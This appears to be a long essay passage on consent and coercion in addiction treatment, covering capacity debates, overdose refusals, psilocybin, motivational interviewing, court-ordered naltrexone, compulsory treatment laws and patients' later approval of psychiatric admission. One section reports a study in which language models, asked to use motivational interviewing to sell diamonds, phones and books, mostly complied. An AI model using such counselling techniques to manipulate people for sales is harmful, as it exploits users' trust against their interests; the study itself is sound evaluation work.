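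Henden and Bærøe would therefore judge each volunteer separately, and they defend this by comparing possible harms. If researchers presume that nobody can consent, some people will go on using street heroin when they would have been safer in the trial, but if they presume that everybody can, some who might have managed to stop will get a regular supply instead. Individual assessment should reduce both mistakes if assessors can tell the two groups apart. Henden and Bærøe admit that they have no direct evidence of how volunteers decide.

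In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Research on Heroin-Assisted Treatment* (2015), Susanne Uusitalo and Barbara Broers object that the definition would rule out too much ordinary consent, such as that of a woman with untreatable cancer who joins a trial to gain a couple of months of life. In *Addiction, Voluntary Choice, and Informed Consent*, Henden replies that she might find an earlier death acceptable and still prefer the trial. But he accepts that someone who chooses euthanasia only to escape a lingering, extremely painful death does not choose it voluntarily.

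A patient with a burst appendix agrees to surgery because the alternative is death, and surgeons rightly treat that consent as valid. A lack of good alternatives therefore isn't enough to invalidate consent, unless somebody has wrongly removed them or the patient is mistaken about them. A volunteer who is mistaken is easier to help. A researcher can ask what else she thinks she could do, tell her about programmes she hasn't tried, and ask for her consent again after she has had time to consider them.

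### Unstable judgement and stable but narrow values

In *Addiction*, Neil Levy (2018) argues that addiction affects people's judgement more than their control over what they do. He starts from experiments in which monkeys received squirts of fruit juice. At first, their dopamine surged when the juice arrived. Once they had learned that a light or tone came before the juice, their dopamine surged at the signal instead. Levy concludes that dopamine surges when things turn out better than expected. Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, so each dose registers as better than expected, even for someone who has taken the drug a thousand times.

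Levy argues that reminders of the drug can then change what people believe they should do. A woman who has given up drinking might run into an old drinking companion and think it would be fun to catch up. Her friend suggests a bar they used to like. By the time they sit down, she sincerely believes that one drink would be fine because she has had a stressful day. At each step she acts on her own judgement, but she has little control over how that judgement changes. (Levy accepts that if the dopamine response to drugs turns out to be no larger than to other rewards, this may be ordinary weakness of will.)

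Levy (2015), in *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent*, argues that people with addictions can give reliable consent, because they choose against their real preferences only in certain circumstances, which research trials do not recreate. A scheduled appointment in an office is unlike an evening in a bar. But an offer of heroin is itself a strong reminder of heroin, so a careful researcher would ask for consent more than once, on different days, before the volunteer has seen a syringe.

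Stable answers may not be enough, though. Henden argues that when people use a drug for years to manage their emotions, they can gradually care less about everything else, including hobbies, friends and family, until the drug is central to their idea of a good life. Someone in this state may want the drug every day and see nothing wrong with that. Henden thinks their autonomy is still impaired, because they did not direct the process that formed their values and now find it hard to want a different life.

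This helps to explain John's case, but it also gives assessors a lot of power. Many people, including some monks and professional athletes, end up with narrow values through processes they did not direct. Henden answers that emotional problems drive the change in addiction, and that the change typically leads to behaviour that damages the person's life. He also recognises that a person with reduced autonomy may still have capacity, depending on the decision and on where the assessor sets the threshold.

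Each of these views predicts something that researchers could look for.

| View | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Charland: severe addiction casts doubt on capacity | Sober volunteers reason badly about heroin but normally about other treatments |
| Foddy and Savulescu: a strong appetite leaves consent intact | Sober volunteers weigh up an offer of heroin as well as other people weigh up things they badly want |
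| Henden and Bærøe: beliefs about the options matter most | Many volunteers enrol because they think they can't stop, and some change their minds after learning of other help |
| Levy: judgement fails only in certain settings | Answers stay the same from day to day in the clinic but change around reminders of the drug |
| Henden: values can be stable but narrowed by addiction | Volunteers give steady answers but struggle to describe a life without the drug |

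Several of these possibilities could be true of different people in the same trial. Until researchers have tested these possibilities, the safest policy is to presume capacity, as doctors do for other adults, but to assess everyone in this group individually.

### Refusing care after an overdose

Naloxone blocks opioids and can, within minutes, revive someone who has stopped breathing. It may wear off before the opioid does, so doctors usually ask revived patients to stay for observation. According to *Variations in the California Emergency Medical Services Response to Opioid Use Disorder*, the usual advice is at least an hour, though some groups recommend up to six. Many patients leave early, including some who can clearly explain the risks.

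*Revive and Refuse* (Marshall, Derse and colleagues, 2024) argues that some of these refusals are not autonomous even though the patients appear to have capacity. *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals* (Smith, Smolenski and colleagues, 2024) summarises that paper's reasons. The patient may still be slightly intoxicated, or the naloxone may have put them into withdrawal. People with opioid addictions also tend to take bigger risks, prefer immediate rewards and have more trouble planning. A patient who feels terrible now may therefore give little weight to a danger two hours away.

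In *Autonomy, thin and thick*, Burdman (2024) suspects that Marshall and colleagues are right, but thinks their conclusion requires a change in how doctors understand autonomy. Most medical ethicists use a "thin" idea of autonomy, which counts a choice as autonomous if it fits the person's own considered values, whatever those are. Some revived patients seem untroubled by having nearly died. If that attitude fits the rest of their values, the thin idea gives doctors no grounds for objecting. Burdman proposes a somewhat "thicker" idea, which also requires the person to have a basic ability to recognise what matters in the situation.

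But many other patients would fail the same test. Smith and colleagues interviewed people with heart failure who were deciding whether to have a mechanical pump implanted. One man knew he had only a 60% chance of surviving a year without it, and compared this to the risk of being hit by a lorry while changing a tyre. Others disliked the idea of tubes coming out of their bodies. Smith and colleagues think biases like these may reduce autonomy without removing capacity. Few doctors would implant a pump against a patient's wishes just because he had made a poor comparison.

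The revived patients may also be right about the danger. Bioethics Today's *Why Patients Leave* reports that the vast majority are not at risk of a second overdose when the naloxone wears off. Studies of people who left early have found few such deaths, but most of those people had taken heroin or morphine. The Californian researchers' review found little or no evidence on fentanyl, which is much stronger.

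Paramedics increasingly face these refusals. In Connecticut records, transport refusals and bystander use of naloxone both rose between late 2019 and mid-2024. According to *Impact of Bystander Naloxone on Emergency Medical Transport Refusal After Opioid Overdose*, patients revived by a bystander were more likely to refuse to go to hospital. The standard advice, given in *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, is to respect the refusal of anyone who has capacity, even if that capacity may be temporary, and to resume treatment if they lose it again.

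A doctor who is uneasy about a patient's values has good reason to look harder at whether the patient has capacity, since a hurried assessment can easily miss a problem, but that unease is too weak a reason to hold the patient by force. The doctor could ask why the patient wants to leave, treat the withdrawal symptoms and then ask again. If the patient still wants to leave, the doctor can send them home with naloxone and, ideally, a friend who knows how to use it.

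### Agreeing to want different things

A person's present desires may undermine their consent to a treatment. If the treatment changes desires, the person may also agree to it without knowing what it will be like to want different things.

The philosopher L. A. Paul examines this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her example, you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all become vampires, and they say that they love their new lives and that you can't possibly understand until you try. Normally you would decide by imagining each outcome and asking how much you would value it. Here you can't, because you don't know what it is like to be a vampire and becoming one would change what you value. You may find the idea of drinking blood disgusting now, but as a vampire you would enjoy it.

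Paul thinks real choices, such as having a first child, can have the same structure. In her view, you can still choose rationally if you instead ask whether you want to discover what your new life and preferences would be like.

One reply is that people can rely on evidence from others. If nine in ten patients are glad they took a drug, that seems a good reason to take it. Paul answers that averages may not tell you how you in particular would respond, and that deciding by them alone sets aside your own point of view. It is also unclear whether the patients' gladness is good evidence, since the drug may have helped cause it.

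Even if Paul is right, patients may still be able to consent to such treatments, because consent doesn't require knowing what an outcome will feel like. People can validly consent to a first pregnancy or an amputation, for example. They need to know roughly what may happen and which parts of it they can't yet imagine. Paul's argument is therefore a reason for doctors to be open about what patients can't know in advance, but not a reason to refuse to treat them.

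The problem is also smaller for some treatments than for others. Someone who was sober for six months before a relapse has some idea of what it is like to crave alcohol less. Most people have lost their appetite during an illness, though they may never have gone for months without looking forward to a meal. A patient taking a drug that wears off can treat the first few weeks as an experiment and then decide whether to continue.

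Psychedelic treatment is much closer to Paul's example. A patient typically takes psilocybin, the active ingredient in "magic mushrooms", once or twice with therapists present. The drug wears off within hours, but its effects on the person may last. In a trial led by Michael Bogenschutz (2022), people with alcohol use disorder who took psilocybin with psychotherapy drank heavily on about 10% of days over the following eight months. Those given an antihistamine as a placebo did so on about 24% of days.

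Some people change in ways they did not seek. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011) found that volunteers who had a full mystical experience on psilocybin became more open to new ideas and experiences, and that many remained so more than a year later. A patient who wanted only to drink less might leave treatment with a new interest in religion and less interest in their job.

*Ethics and ego dissolution* (William Smith and Dominic Sisti, 2020) proposes an "enhanced" form of consent for this reason. Doctors would discuss the medical risks as well as possible changes in personality and worldview, using prompts to help patients think about them. Patients also need to agree beforehand on what the therapists may do during the session, such as holding their hand, because they may not be able to decide once the drug takes effect.

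Warning patients that their values may change matters more with psilocybin than with ordinary psychotherapy, which can also change values but rarely comes with a warning. Psychotherapy clients usually change over months and can stop going if they dislike the direction, but nobody can leave a psilocybin session halfway through its effects. A more serious problem with warnings is that psychedelics make people suggestible, so a patient who has heard that they may meet God might be more likely to have that experience. Doctors can reduce this risk by describing a range of experiences, including dull and frightening ones, but they probably can't remove it.

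### What a patient would need to know

Agreeing to take a drug is different from agreeing to the desires it may cause. A man with Parkinson's disease who takes his medicine after being properly warned that it may cause an urge to gamble has accepted a risk. He has not asked for the urge or agreed that his doctors may ignore it if it comes. Someone who takes semaglutide to lose their taste for alcohol, by contrast, has consented to the change itself.

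To consent to either the risk or the change, a patient would need to know:

- which desires might weaken, grow or appear, including those the treatment is not meant to affect, and how often this happens;
- what the change could look like in an ordinary week, such as no longer caring what is for dinner or spending evenings on betting sites;
- that they might not notice the change or might not mind it, and whether they would like a partner or friend to watch for it;
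- that their opinion of the treatment may change along with their desires, and that they need a separate self-binding directive if they want doctors to treat them despite a later refusal;
- how long the effects are likely to last, and which of them might remain after they stop;
- what else they could try, including a lower dose or no treatment;
- what nobody knows yet, and what they may be unable to imagine beforehand.

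A signature shows only that the patient received this information. To check whether the patient appreciates what the change would mean for their own life, a doctor could ask them to describe a normal Saturday six months from now, first with the change and then without it. Someone like John might describe the sober Saturday as empty. The doctor could then introduce him to a few people who have been sober for a year and put off the decision until he has talked to them.

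## Pressure, from persuasion to compulsion

Consent has to be voluntary as well as informed. A patient may understand a treatment perfectly but agree to it only because a judge, a landlord or a spouse has made it hard to refuse. Anyone judging a change in a patient's desires therefore needs to know how hard other people pushed for it and whether the patient could reasonably have said no.

### Five kinds of pressure

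In 2008, the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked ways of getting a reluctant patient to accept treatment, from the mildest to the most forceful. They thought clinicians needed a stronger justification for each step up. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* calls their model the most influential in mental healthcare. The table applies the model to a man whose doctor wants him to take naltrexone for his drinking.

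| Pressure | Example | Does a "yes" still count as consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The doctor explains what the drug does and why it might help | Yes |
| Interpersonal leverage | A counsellor he likes lets him see that a refusal would disappoint her | Usually |
| Inducement | The clinic offers him shopping vouchers for turning up to his injections | Usually |
| Threat | His landlord says he will evict him unless he takes the drug | Not if he has no reasonable alternative |
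| Compulsion | A court has him detained and treated | Nobody needs his "yes" |

The ranking doesn't always match how much pressure a patient feels. He may care little about a voucher but find it very hard to bear the disappointment of the one person who has stood by him. In *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry*, a study of psychiatric staff, some used their personal relationships with patients to influence them almost all the time, while others thought this was wrong. The staff saw no problem with small inducements such as a coffee, a walk or an extra cigarette, but were very uneasy about using support or treatment itself as the reward.

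### Telling an offer from a threat

Offers and threats can use the same words. To tell them apart, Szmukler and Appelbaum used a test from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than a "moral baseline", meaning the way the other party ought to treat them anyway. Otherwise it is an offer.

Suppose a nurse tells a patient that she can't leave the hospital unless she takes her medication. If the patient came in voluntarily, she has a right to leave, and the nurse is threatening to take it away. If a court has committed her for six weeks and the hospital is now willing to let her out early on condition that she takes her medication, the nurse is making an offer, because refusing would leave the patient no worse off than she already was under the court order.

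Wertheimer thought that only some threats were coercive. A robber who threatens to take a cashier's sandwich unless she hands over the day's takings has not coerced her, because she could reasonably let him have the sandwich. On this view, agreement stops counting as consent when a threat leaves the person with no reasonable alternative.

*When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* argues that this test misses some cases. It borrows an example in which a notorious mobster asks a grocer to sell him apples below the market price. The mobster does not intend to hurt anyone, but the grocer reasonably assumes that he does, and sells. The paper then describes Alex, who has schizophrenia and has come to a hospital to talk to a psychiatrist. In the room he sees the bench where staff once strapped him down, and a security guard sits outside the door. The psychiatrist has no legal grounds to keep him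 and only tries to persuade him to stay, and Alex agrees after looking at the bench.

The psychiatrist used the mildest pressure in the table, yet Alex had good reason to believe he couldn't leave. The paper therefore counts a proposal as coercive if the patient justifiably believes that refusing will make them worse off than they ought to be. Such beliefs are probably common. In a study of 100 patients recently admitted to a psychiatric hospital in south London, two thirds of the voluntary patients were unsure whether they were free to leave.

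Alex's agreement can be invalid without the psychiatrist being to blame, just as a patient's consent can be invalid because a letter about the risks got lost in the post. So saying that she coerced him need not be unfair to her, even though she threatened nothing. She could easily fix the problem by telling him at the start that he can go home whatever he decides, and by talking to him in a room without a bench.

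### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a form of counselling for people who are ambivalent about changing. William Miller first described it in 1983 and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. When a counsellor argues for sobriety, a drinker will often respond by arguing for drinking, so the counsellor tries to get the drinker to make the case for change.

SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a guide from the US government's agency for addiction and mental health services, describes how a counsellor asks an open question, such as what happened the last time the client drank, and then mostly listens. If the client says he drinks because he is lonely, the counsellor guesses at what lies behind this and says it to him, perhaps that he finds it hard to make friends. Her guess was a good one if he goes on to say more, and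 if he corrects her, she tries again.

She also listens for "change talk", anything the client says in favour of changing, such as that he wants to cut down, that he could, or that he has already skipped a party. When she hears it, she asks him to say more. She does not argue with "sustain talk", his reasons for carrying on as before, but she avoids drawing it out. *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (Miller and Rollnick, 2009) describes clients as "literally talking themselves into change".

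*What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller, 2025) reports that researchers have published more than 2,000 controlled trials of the method. Many found benefits, though usually modest ones. *Motivational interviewing for substance use reduction* (Rosemarie Schwenker and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 trials with 22,776 participants. People who had the interviews used less alcohol or drugs than people who had no treatment, but the difference was small after a few months. The method did about as well as other active treatments, and the reviewers had little confidence in much of the evidence.

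Most of these trials also never checked what the counsellors actually did. Forsberg and colleagues point out that the method worked less well in trials where counsellors followed a manual. In one of these, Miller wrote the manual and trained and supervised the therapists, and the treatment had no effect on drug use.

A later analysis of what the clients said suggests a reason. The manual required therapists to end the single session by drawing up a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. About two thirds of the clients grew more committed as they talked, and they stayed almost entirely off drugs for the next year. The other third also grew more committed at first, but their commitment fell back to zero when the planning began, and they went on using drugs often. This after-the-fact explanation suggests that even gentle pressure can backfire.

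Critics also worry that the method is manipulative. Black and Helgason (2018), in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, explain that a counsellor who draws out only the reasons for change may lead someone to neglect good reasons against it. Defenders reply that the method can't work unless the change fits values the client already holds. The method often fails, which gives this reply some support, but Black and Helgason note that these failures don't show that nobody was manipulated.

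The defenders' reply is weaker than it looks, because people's values conflict. A man may care about his liver and also about his evenings in the pub with his brother. Both values are his own, but the counsellor decides which one he spends the hour talking about. This seems acceptable when he has come for help with his drinking and knows what the counsellor is trying to do. When the right choice depends on the client, as with whether to donate a kidney, the counsellor should ask about both sides equally. Miller and Rollnick accept this approach for counsellors who want to avoid influencing the choice, though they don't regard it as motivational interviewing.

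Miller and Rollnick consider it unethical to use the method to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or get people to agree to take part in research. When a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer to help it increase sales, they responded in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI* that the method was "never to be used" for selling or for the provider's benefit. In the 2013 edition of their textbook, they add that the more a counsellor has personally invested in a particular outcome, the less appropriate it is to draw out one side of the argument. They rule this out altogether when the counsellor also has coercive power over the client. Their rule would exclude, for example, a probation officer whose bonus depended on how many clients started naltrexone.

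### Chatbots that use the method

Counsellors need a lot of practice to do motivational interviewing well, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Mahmood, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, had 106 smokers talk to one. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In an automated assessment, 98% of the chatbot's remarks fitted the method, a higher share than for human counsellors, but the smokers rated its empathy lower than people typically rate a human counsellor's.

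The study had no comparison group, and some smokers might have gained confidence just from spending 15 minutes thinking about quitting. Feeling able to quit also doesn't mean that a smoker will quit.

Other tests have been smaller or have measured outcomes less directly related to behaviour. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a test by Jörke and colleagues in which 16 people talked to a version of GPT-4 about exercise. The model kept a supportive tone in 84% of its remarks and tended to ask open questions rather than give unrequested advice. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) reports that a chatbot which adjusted to how ready people were to change could help those with mixed feelings about their diet to form intentions. None of these studies shows that people changed their behaviour over the following months.

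A chatbot can follow motivational interviewing closely and still break the main rule set by the method's founders. In *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, Kong and Moon (2025) asked five models released in 2024 to use the method to sell things. All five explained how to sell neutral products such as diamonds, phones and books, usually without any warning. They helped much less often with alcohol and cigarettes. GPT-4 refused every time, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2, helped in about half the cases.

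GPT-4o scored 95% on a test of knowledge about motivational interviewing and still gave advice on selling diamonds. The models seem to have judged whether the product was harmful, but the method's founders objected to using it for any kind of selling. Prompting the models to consider the method's purpose and ethics before they answered improved the results. Kong and Moon tested only explicit requests, but a company that earns more when people keep chatting would have a financial interest in the conversation even if it never asked the model to sell anything.

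### Naltrexone and the courts

Naltrexone can also prevent relapse in people addicted to heroin or other opioids. For about a month after each injection, a dose of heroin has little or no effect. Patients have to stop taking opioids for a week or more before the first injection, or it will put them into sudden withdrawal. Some American judges and prison officials like the drug because, unlike methadone and buprenorphine, it isn't an opioid and nobody can sell it on the street as a way to get high.

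The main trial in this setting is *Extended-Release Naltrexone to Prevent Opioid Relapse in Criminal Justice Offenders* (2016). Joshua Lee and colleagues recruited 308 people with a history of opioid dependence and recent involvement in the criminal justice system, such as jail, probation or parole. Half received naltrexone injections for 24 weeks, and half received brief counselling and referrals to other treatment. During those weeks, 43% of the naltrexone group relapsed, compared with 64% of the others. About a year after the injections stopped, the two groups had the same proportion of opioid-free urine tests. Over the whole study, there were no overdoses in the naltrexone group and seven in the other.

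Everyone in the trial had volunteered and wanted treatment without opioids. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who take naltrexone only because a judge insists on it.

Wertheimer's test distinguishes a court's offers from its threats. Suppose a woman convicted of theft faces a fair sentence of six months in prison, and the judge will give her probation if she takes naltrexone. If she refuses, she gets the sentence she would have had anyway, so this is an offer and she can consent to it. If the usual sentence for such a theft is probation, and the judge will send her to prison only because she refuses the drug, the judge is making a threat. Few people could reasonably be expected to choose prison, so her agreement would not be valid consent.

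Many real cases are harder because people disagree about the baseline. When a court offers treatment instead of a year in prison for possessing heroin, someone who thinks the crime deserves that sentence will see a generous offer, while someone who thinks nobody should go to prison for possession will see a threat, even if they agree on the facts. A judge who allows only naltrexone also takes away an option the patient would otherwise have, because outside the courts she could ask for methadone or buprenorphine. In 2022 the US Department of Justice warned that courts that stop people from taking prescribed medication for opioid addiction may be breaking disability law.

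Anyone judging consent also can't rely on who made the referral. *Addiction, Competence and Coercion* (2014) cites evidence that about 35% of people sent to treatment by a court did not feel coerced, while a similar share of those who referred themselves did feel coerced, perhaps because of pressure such as a spouse threatening to leave.

### Can forced treatment create autonomy?

In *Denying autonomy in order to create it*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan (2008) went further and defended treating people who refuse. He argued that addiction is itself a kind of coercion, since addicted people can't direct their own lives. If a drug such as naltrexone can relieve their craving, then doctors who force it on them for a short time may be restoring the autonomy they seem to take away. Once free of the craving, the patients could then decide whether to continue.

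He compared this to rehabilitation after a severe injury. A newly paralysed patient may say that life is no longer worth living and refuse all treatment. Staff often don't accept the refusal straight away, because they know that many such patients come to feel differently once they learn what their new life is like.

John, the drinker who could hardly imagine being sober, was a little like the paralysed patient, in that both rejected a life they hadn't yet experienced. But a rehabilitation team usually responds to a refusal by talking, waiting and asking again. It would need much stronger grounds to hold the patient down and inject him.

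Susanne Uusitalo and Yvette van der Eijk (2016) argue in *Scientific and conceptual flaws of coercive treatment models in addiction* that brain research does not support the claim that addicted people can't direct their lives, because changes in the brain don't dictate what drug users do. Other critics object that courts could end up supervising people charged with minor offences for months, and that someone who loses a job or a flat because of compulsory treatment may have less control over their life than before.

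Caplan's argument also depends on the treatment working. Naltrexone blocks heroin's usual effect, but the patient may still want the drug as badly as ever. A man who abstains only because heroin no longer works on him is no closer to the will he wants to have than one who abstains because he is locked in a cell. In the 2016 trial, the reduction in drug use had disappeared within about a year of the last injection, even among volunteers.

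The argument's biggest problem is that it justifies too much. Many people have desires that they can't master and would be glad to lose. If that were enough to justify compulsion, doctors could force semaglutide on someone who binges every night and hates it. Most people would object that she is able to make her own decision about the drug. The same objection applies to forcing treatment on a heroin user who has capacity. If the user lacks capacity, doctors can already justify short-term treatment as being in the patient's interests, without a theory about creating autonomy.

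### Laws that compel treatment

Governments have been widening their powers all the same. Alberta's Compassionate Intervention Act, passed in 2025, lets relatives, health professionals and police officers apply for an order to treat someone whose drug use is likely to seriously harm them or others. A commission can then order up to three months in a secure facility or up to six months of treatment in the community. Manitoba passed a law the same year that lets officials hold severely intoxicated people for up to 72 hours instead of 24. In California, a 2023 law allows counties to detain people who can't keep themselves safe because of a severe addiction, and the last counties had to start applying it by January 2026.

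An older law in the Australian state of Victoria set a narrower test. *Addiction, Competence and Coercion* describes the Severe Substance Dependence Treatment Act 2010, which allows detention for up to 14 days. A person can be detained only if they can't make decisions about their drug use, need urgent treatment to save their life or prevent serious damage to their health, and can't get it in any less restrictive way. The aim is to get them through withdrawal so that they can decide about further treatment themselves. This is close to what Caplan had in mind, but adds a test of capacity.

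Doctors reported that about 40% of those treated in Victoria had stayed abstinent, and thought longer detention would have raised the figure. *Addiction, Competence and Coercion* concludes that involuntary treatment is better than none. But the 40% figure can't show this, because nobody knows how many similar people would have stopped without being detained.

Studies with comparison groups are less encouraging. In *The effectiveness of compulsory drug treatment*, Dan Werb and colleagues (2016) screened 430 studies and found only nine good enough to include in their review. Three found no significant difference between compulsory treatment and the alternative, and two had unclear results. Two found that people reoffended more after compulsory treatment, and two found improvements in reoffending or drug use.

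Anees Bahji and colleagues (2023) reviewed a wider set of 42 studies in *Effectiveness of Involuntary Treatment for Individuals With Substance Use Disorders*. Of the 22 that compared involuntary with voluntary treatment, ten found worse outcomes in the involuntary group, five found no significant difference and seven found better outcomes. The improvements were mainly in how long people stayed in treatment, which would be expected if they weren't allowed to leave.

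Comparisons like these can mislead in either direction, since people ordered into treatment are often more severely ill, and "treatment" covers very different things. In Malaysia, Martin Wegman and colleagues (2017) followed 89 people leaving compulsory detention centres and 95 people from voluntary clinics that provided methadone. Half of the detention group had relapsed within 31 days, compared with 352 days for the clinic group. Some of that gap must come from the methadone, which the detention centres did not offer. The study is therefore good evidence against detaining people without medication, but weaker evidence against ordering them to take it.

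Detention can also put people in danger after their release. People lose their tolerance while they are off opioids, so a dose they used to manage can kill them. Anders Ledberg and Therese Reitan (2022) found that the risk of death among people leaving compulsory care in Sweden was highest in the first two weeks.

Lawmakers also face a problem of timing. *Addiction, Competence and Coercion* compares it to a parent watching a son walk towards a cliff. By the time he is in enough danger to justify force, it may be too late to do much good. Earlier treatment might work better, but nobody can reliably predict which people would otherwise have come to serious harm. With so little evidence, force is easiest to defend where death is close, the person lacks capacity and the order is short. Any such law should also guarantee medication and support on the day the person leaves.

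### Social pressure and semaglutide

People may feel pressure to change their desires even when nobody has made them an offer or a threat. Much of the argument about GLP-1 drugs is about this kind of pressure.

Ryan and Savulescu (2025), in *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy*, defend prescribing semaglutide for weight loss, partly because they think it promotes autonomy. They compare it with Antabuse, which makes people sick if they drink, and with stomach surgery, which can make them feel ill if they overeat. With either treatment, people may want the drink or the food as much as before. Semaglutide reduces the desire itself, which leaves people freer to think about other things. In Frankfurt's terms, it helps them have the desires they want to have.

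Ryan and Savulescu also reject the charge that the drug is an "easy way out". Patients still have to watch what they eat, put up with side effects and keep taking the drug to keep the weight off. They note that newspapers write of celebrities "admitting" to using it. A fat person can therefore face contempt for being fat and then for taking the drug.

In *Weighty matters*, Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen (2025) object that this treats autonomy as a matter for the individual alone. Stigma, discrimination and poverty affect who wants the drug and why. They also fear that governments that treat obesity with injections will feel less need to regulate the food industry or change the conditions that make people ill. They ask whether the problem lies in people's bodies or in unregulated markets.

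Ryan and Savulescu had already answered part of this in their essay. They agree that governments may neglect the causes of obesity, but they see that as a reason to hold governments to account, since withholding a useful drug from patients would not make anyone's food healthier. They add that if public health systems don't pay for semaglutide, poorer patients may turn to risky counterfeits or go without.

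That is a good answer to whether doctors should prescribe the drug, but a weaker one to Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen's point about autonomy. Suppose a woman takes semaglutide because employers keep turning her down for jobs and her last doctor blamed her weight for everything, even a sore throat. These people have treated her worse than they should, as someone carrying out a threat would, but none of them told her to take anything. Losing her desire for food may help her get what she wants, but she wants it partly because she has been treated unfairly.

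Her consent should still count. The prescribing doctor has not threatened her, and refusing to treat her would leave her facing the same discrimination with one fewer option. But the discrimination affects what we can infer from her approval of the change. Her doctor could ask whether she would still want to lose her appetite if nobody ever commented on her weight again. She might say yes, because her knees hurt. If she says no, she may still decide to take the drug, but her later relief could come more from how other people now treat her than from wanting less food.

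## Asking the person before, during and after

Before her first injection, a woman may want semaglutide to take away her appetite. Three months later she may miss looking forward to dinner, and a year after that she may be glad she took the drug. Anyone judging the change has to decide how much weight to give each answer. Psychiatrists have argued about this since the 1970s, mainly over patients they treated against their will, and many have relied on the last answer.

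These researchers usually ask patients about a hospital stay, not about a change in desires. But they put the questions to the same patients more than once, so their studies are still useful evidence of how people's verdicts shift.

### The "thank you" theory

In *Mental Health and Law* (1975), the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed new grounds for committing people to psychiatric hospitals. He thought the criminal law should deal with dangerous behaviour, and that doctors should commit people only if treatment was likely to benefit them.

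In a 1978 review of the book, Jonas Robitscher quoted Stone's test, which was whether a reasonable person with this patient's illness and suffering would give up some freedom in this institution in return for the results that treatment usually achieves in similar cases. Stone also required a serious illness that doctors could diagnose reliably, an "incompetent refusal", and a decent institution where the patient could expect treatment. He called this the "thank you" theory because patients committed on these terms ought to end up thanking their doctors.

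In Stone's version, doctors already had a reason to treat because the patient's refusal was incompetent, so the patient's later gratitude adds little to the justification. Other defenders of commitment have argued more loosely that patients who object to hospital tend to change their minds afterwards. If they drop the requirement that the patient lack capacity, they have to rely on later gratitude to justify overruling people who could have decided for themselves.

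### How many patients change their minds

The first attempts to check were small. Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, interviewed 104 patients in a state hospital and 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had doubted that hospital would do them any good, and 15 of these now thought it had helped. Kane's team re-interviewed 35 patients, selected because they had objected strongly to being committed. Their views had softened, but extreme opinions often soften a little by the second interview, whatever happens in between.

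Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, ran a better test. They interviewed 433 patients, about a third of them involuntary, within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and interviewed 270 of them again about a month after discharge, when no law was compelling them to have treatment. Of the 64 patients who had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said that they had needed it. Only nine of the 198 who had thought they needed hospital changed their minds.

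The 52% overstates the support for Stone's theory, which is about people treated against their will. The figure also covers patients who had come in voluntarily even though they saw no need to, and they were more likely to change their minds than committed patients. Among the committed patients who had seen no need for hospital, 61% still saw none after discharge. Similarly, 44% of those who had felt coerced revised their view, compared with 72% of those who had not.

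Patients who changed their minds about their admission did not necessarily think better of how it was done. Gardner and colleagues also asked patients how much influence, control, choice and freedom they had felt they had over their admission. Their answers were about the same after discharge as before, and they did not think the process had been any fairer. A better mood at the second interview is therefore unlikely to explain the change of mind, since it should have improved these answers too. But some patients may have been unsure from the start, and willing to admit it only once nobody was pushing them into hospital.

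Gardner and colleagues concluded that the name "thank you" was somewhat misleading. People who have been through an ordeal may believe it made them healthier or wiser without feeling grateful to whoever forced them into it.

A much larger study followed involuntary patients in 11 European countries. Researchers interviewed 2,326 people during their first week in hospital, then asked them one and three months after admission to rate, from 0 to 10, how right or wrong it had been to admit them. If a score above 5 counts as approval, 55% approved at one month, when half were still in hospital, and 63% approved at three months.

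The results varied widely between sites. At three months, 86% of patients at the Italian site approved, but only 46% at the Swedish one. Differences in the patients' sex, diagnosis and symptoms did not explain the gaps. Laws and hospital routines also differed and may have mattered. The researchers studied only one to five hospitals in each country, so they could not rank whole countries.

How staff treated patients after admission also seems to matter. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* analysed data from ten of the countries and found that 57.7% of patients who had received medication by force approved of their admission at three months, compared with 64.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for sex and diagnosis.

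Approval can also fade. Researchers in Dublin interviewed 68 people again a year after they had left hospital. The share who said their involuntary admission had been necessary had fallen from 72% at the first interview to 60%. A third had changed their minds, most of them to a less favourable view. Within that year 43% had gone back into hospital, half of them involuntarily, and another forced admission could easily make someone think worse of the first.

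At 22 English hospitals, only 40% of patients interviewed a year after admission thought it had been justified. These studies followed different people and asked different questions, so they don't prove that approval usually rises for a few months and then falls. But anyone who claims that patients are grateful in the end should say when the patients were asked.

### Who answers, and which question

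Many patients never give a second interview, a problem researchers call loss to follow-up. In the 11-country study, 1,497 of the 2,326 patients answered the question at three months, and about 940 of them approved. The true approval rate would have been about 41% if all the missing patients had disapproved, and about 76% if they had all approved. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range shows how much the missing answers could change the result.

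The researchers found that patients who dropped out were similar in age, sex and diagnosis to those who stayed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two groups may still have had different opinions of the hospital, and angrier patients may have been less willing to talk about it. Half of the eligible patients also never had a first interview, because they refused, were too unwell or had already left.

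The wording of the question matters just as much. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a South African study, found that two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been there. The same patients' answers could therefore be used to support or oppose the "thank you" theory, depending on which figure is quoted.

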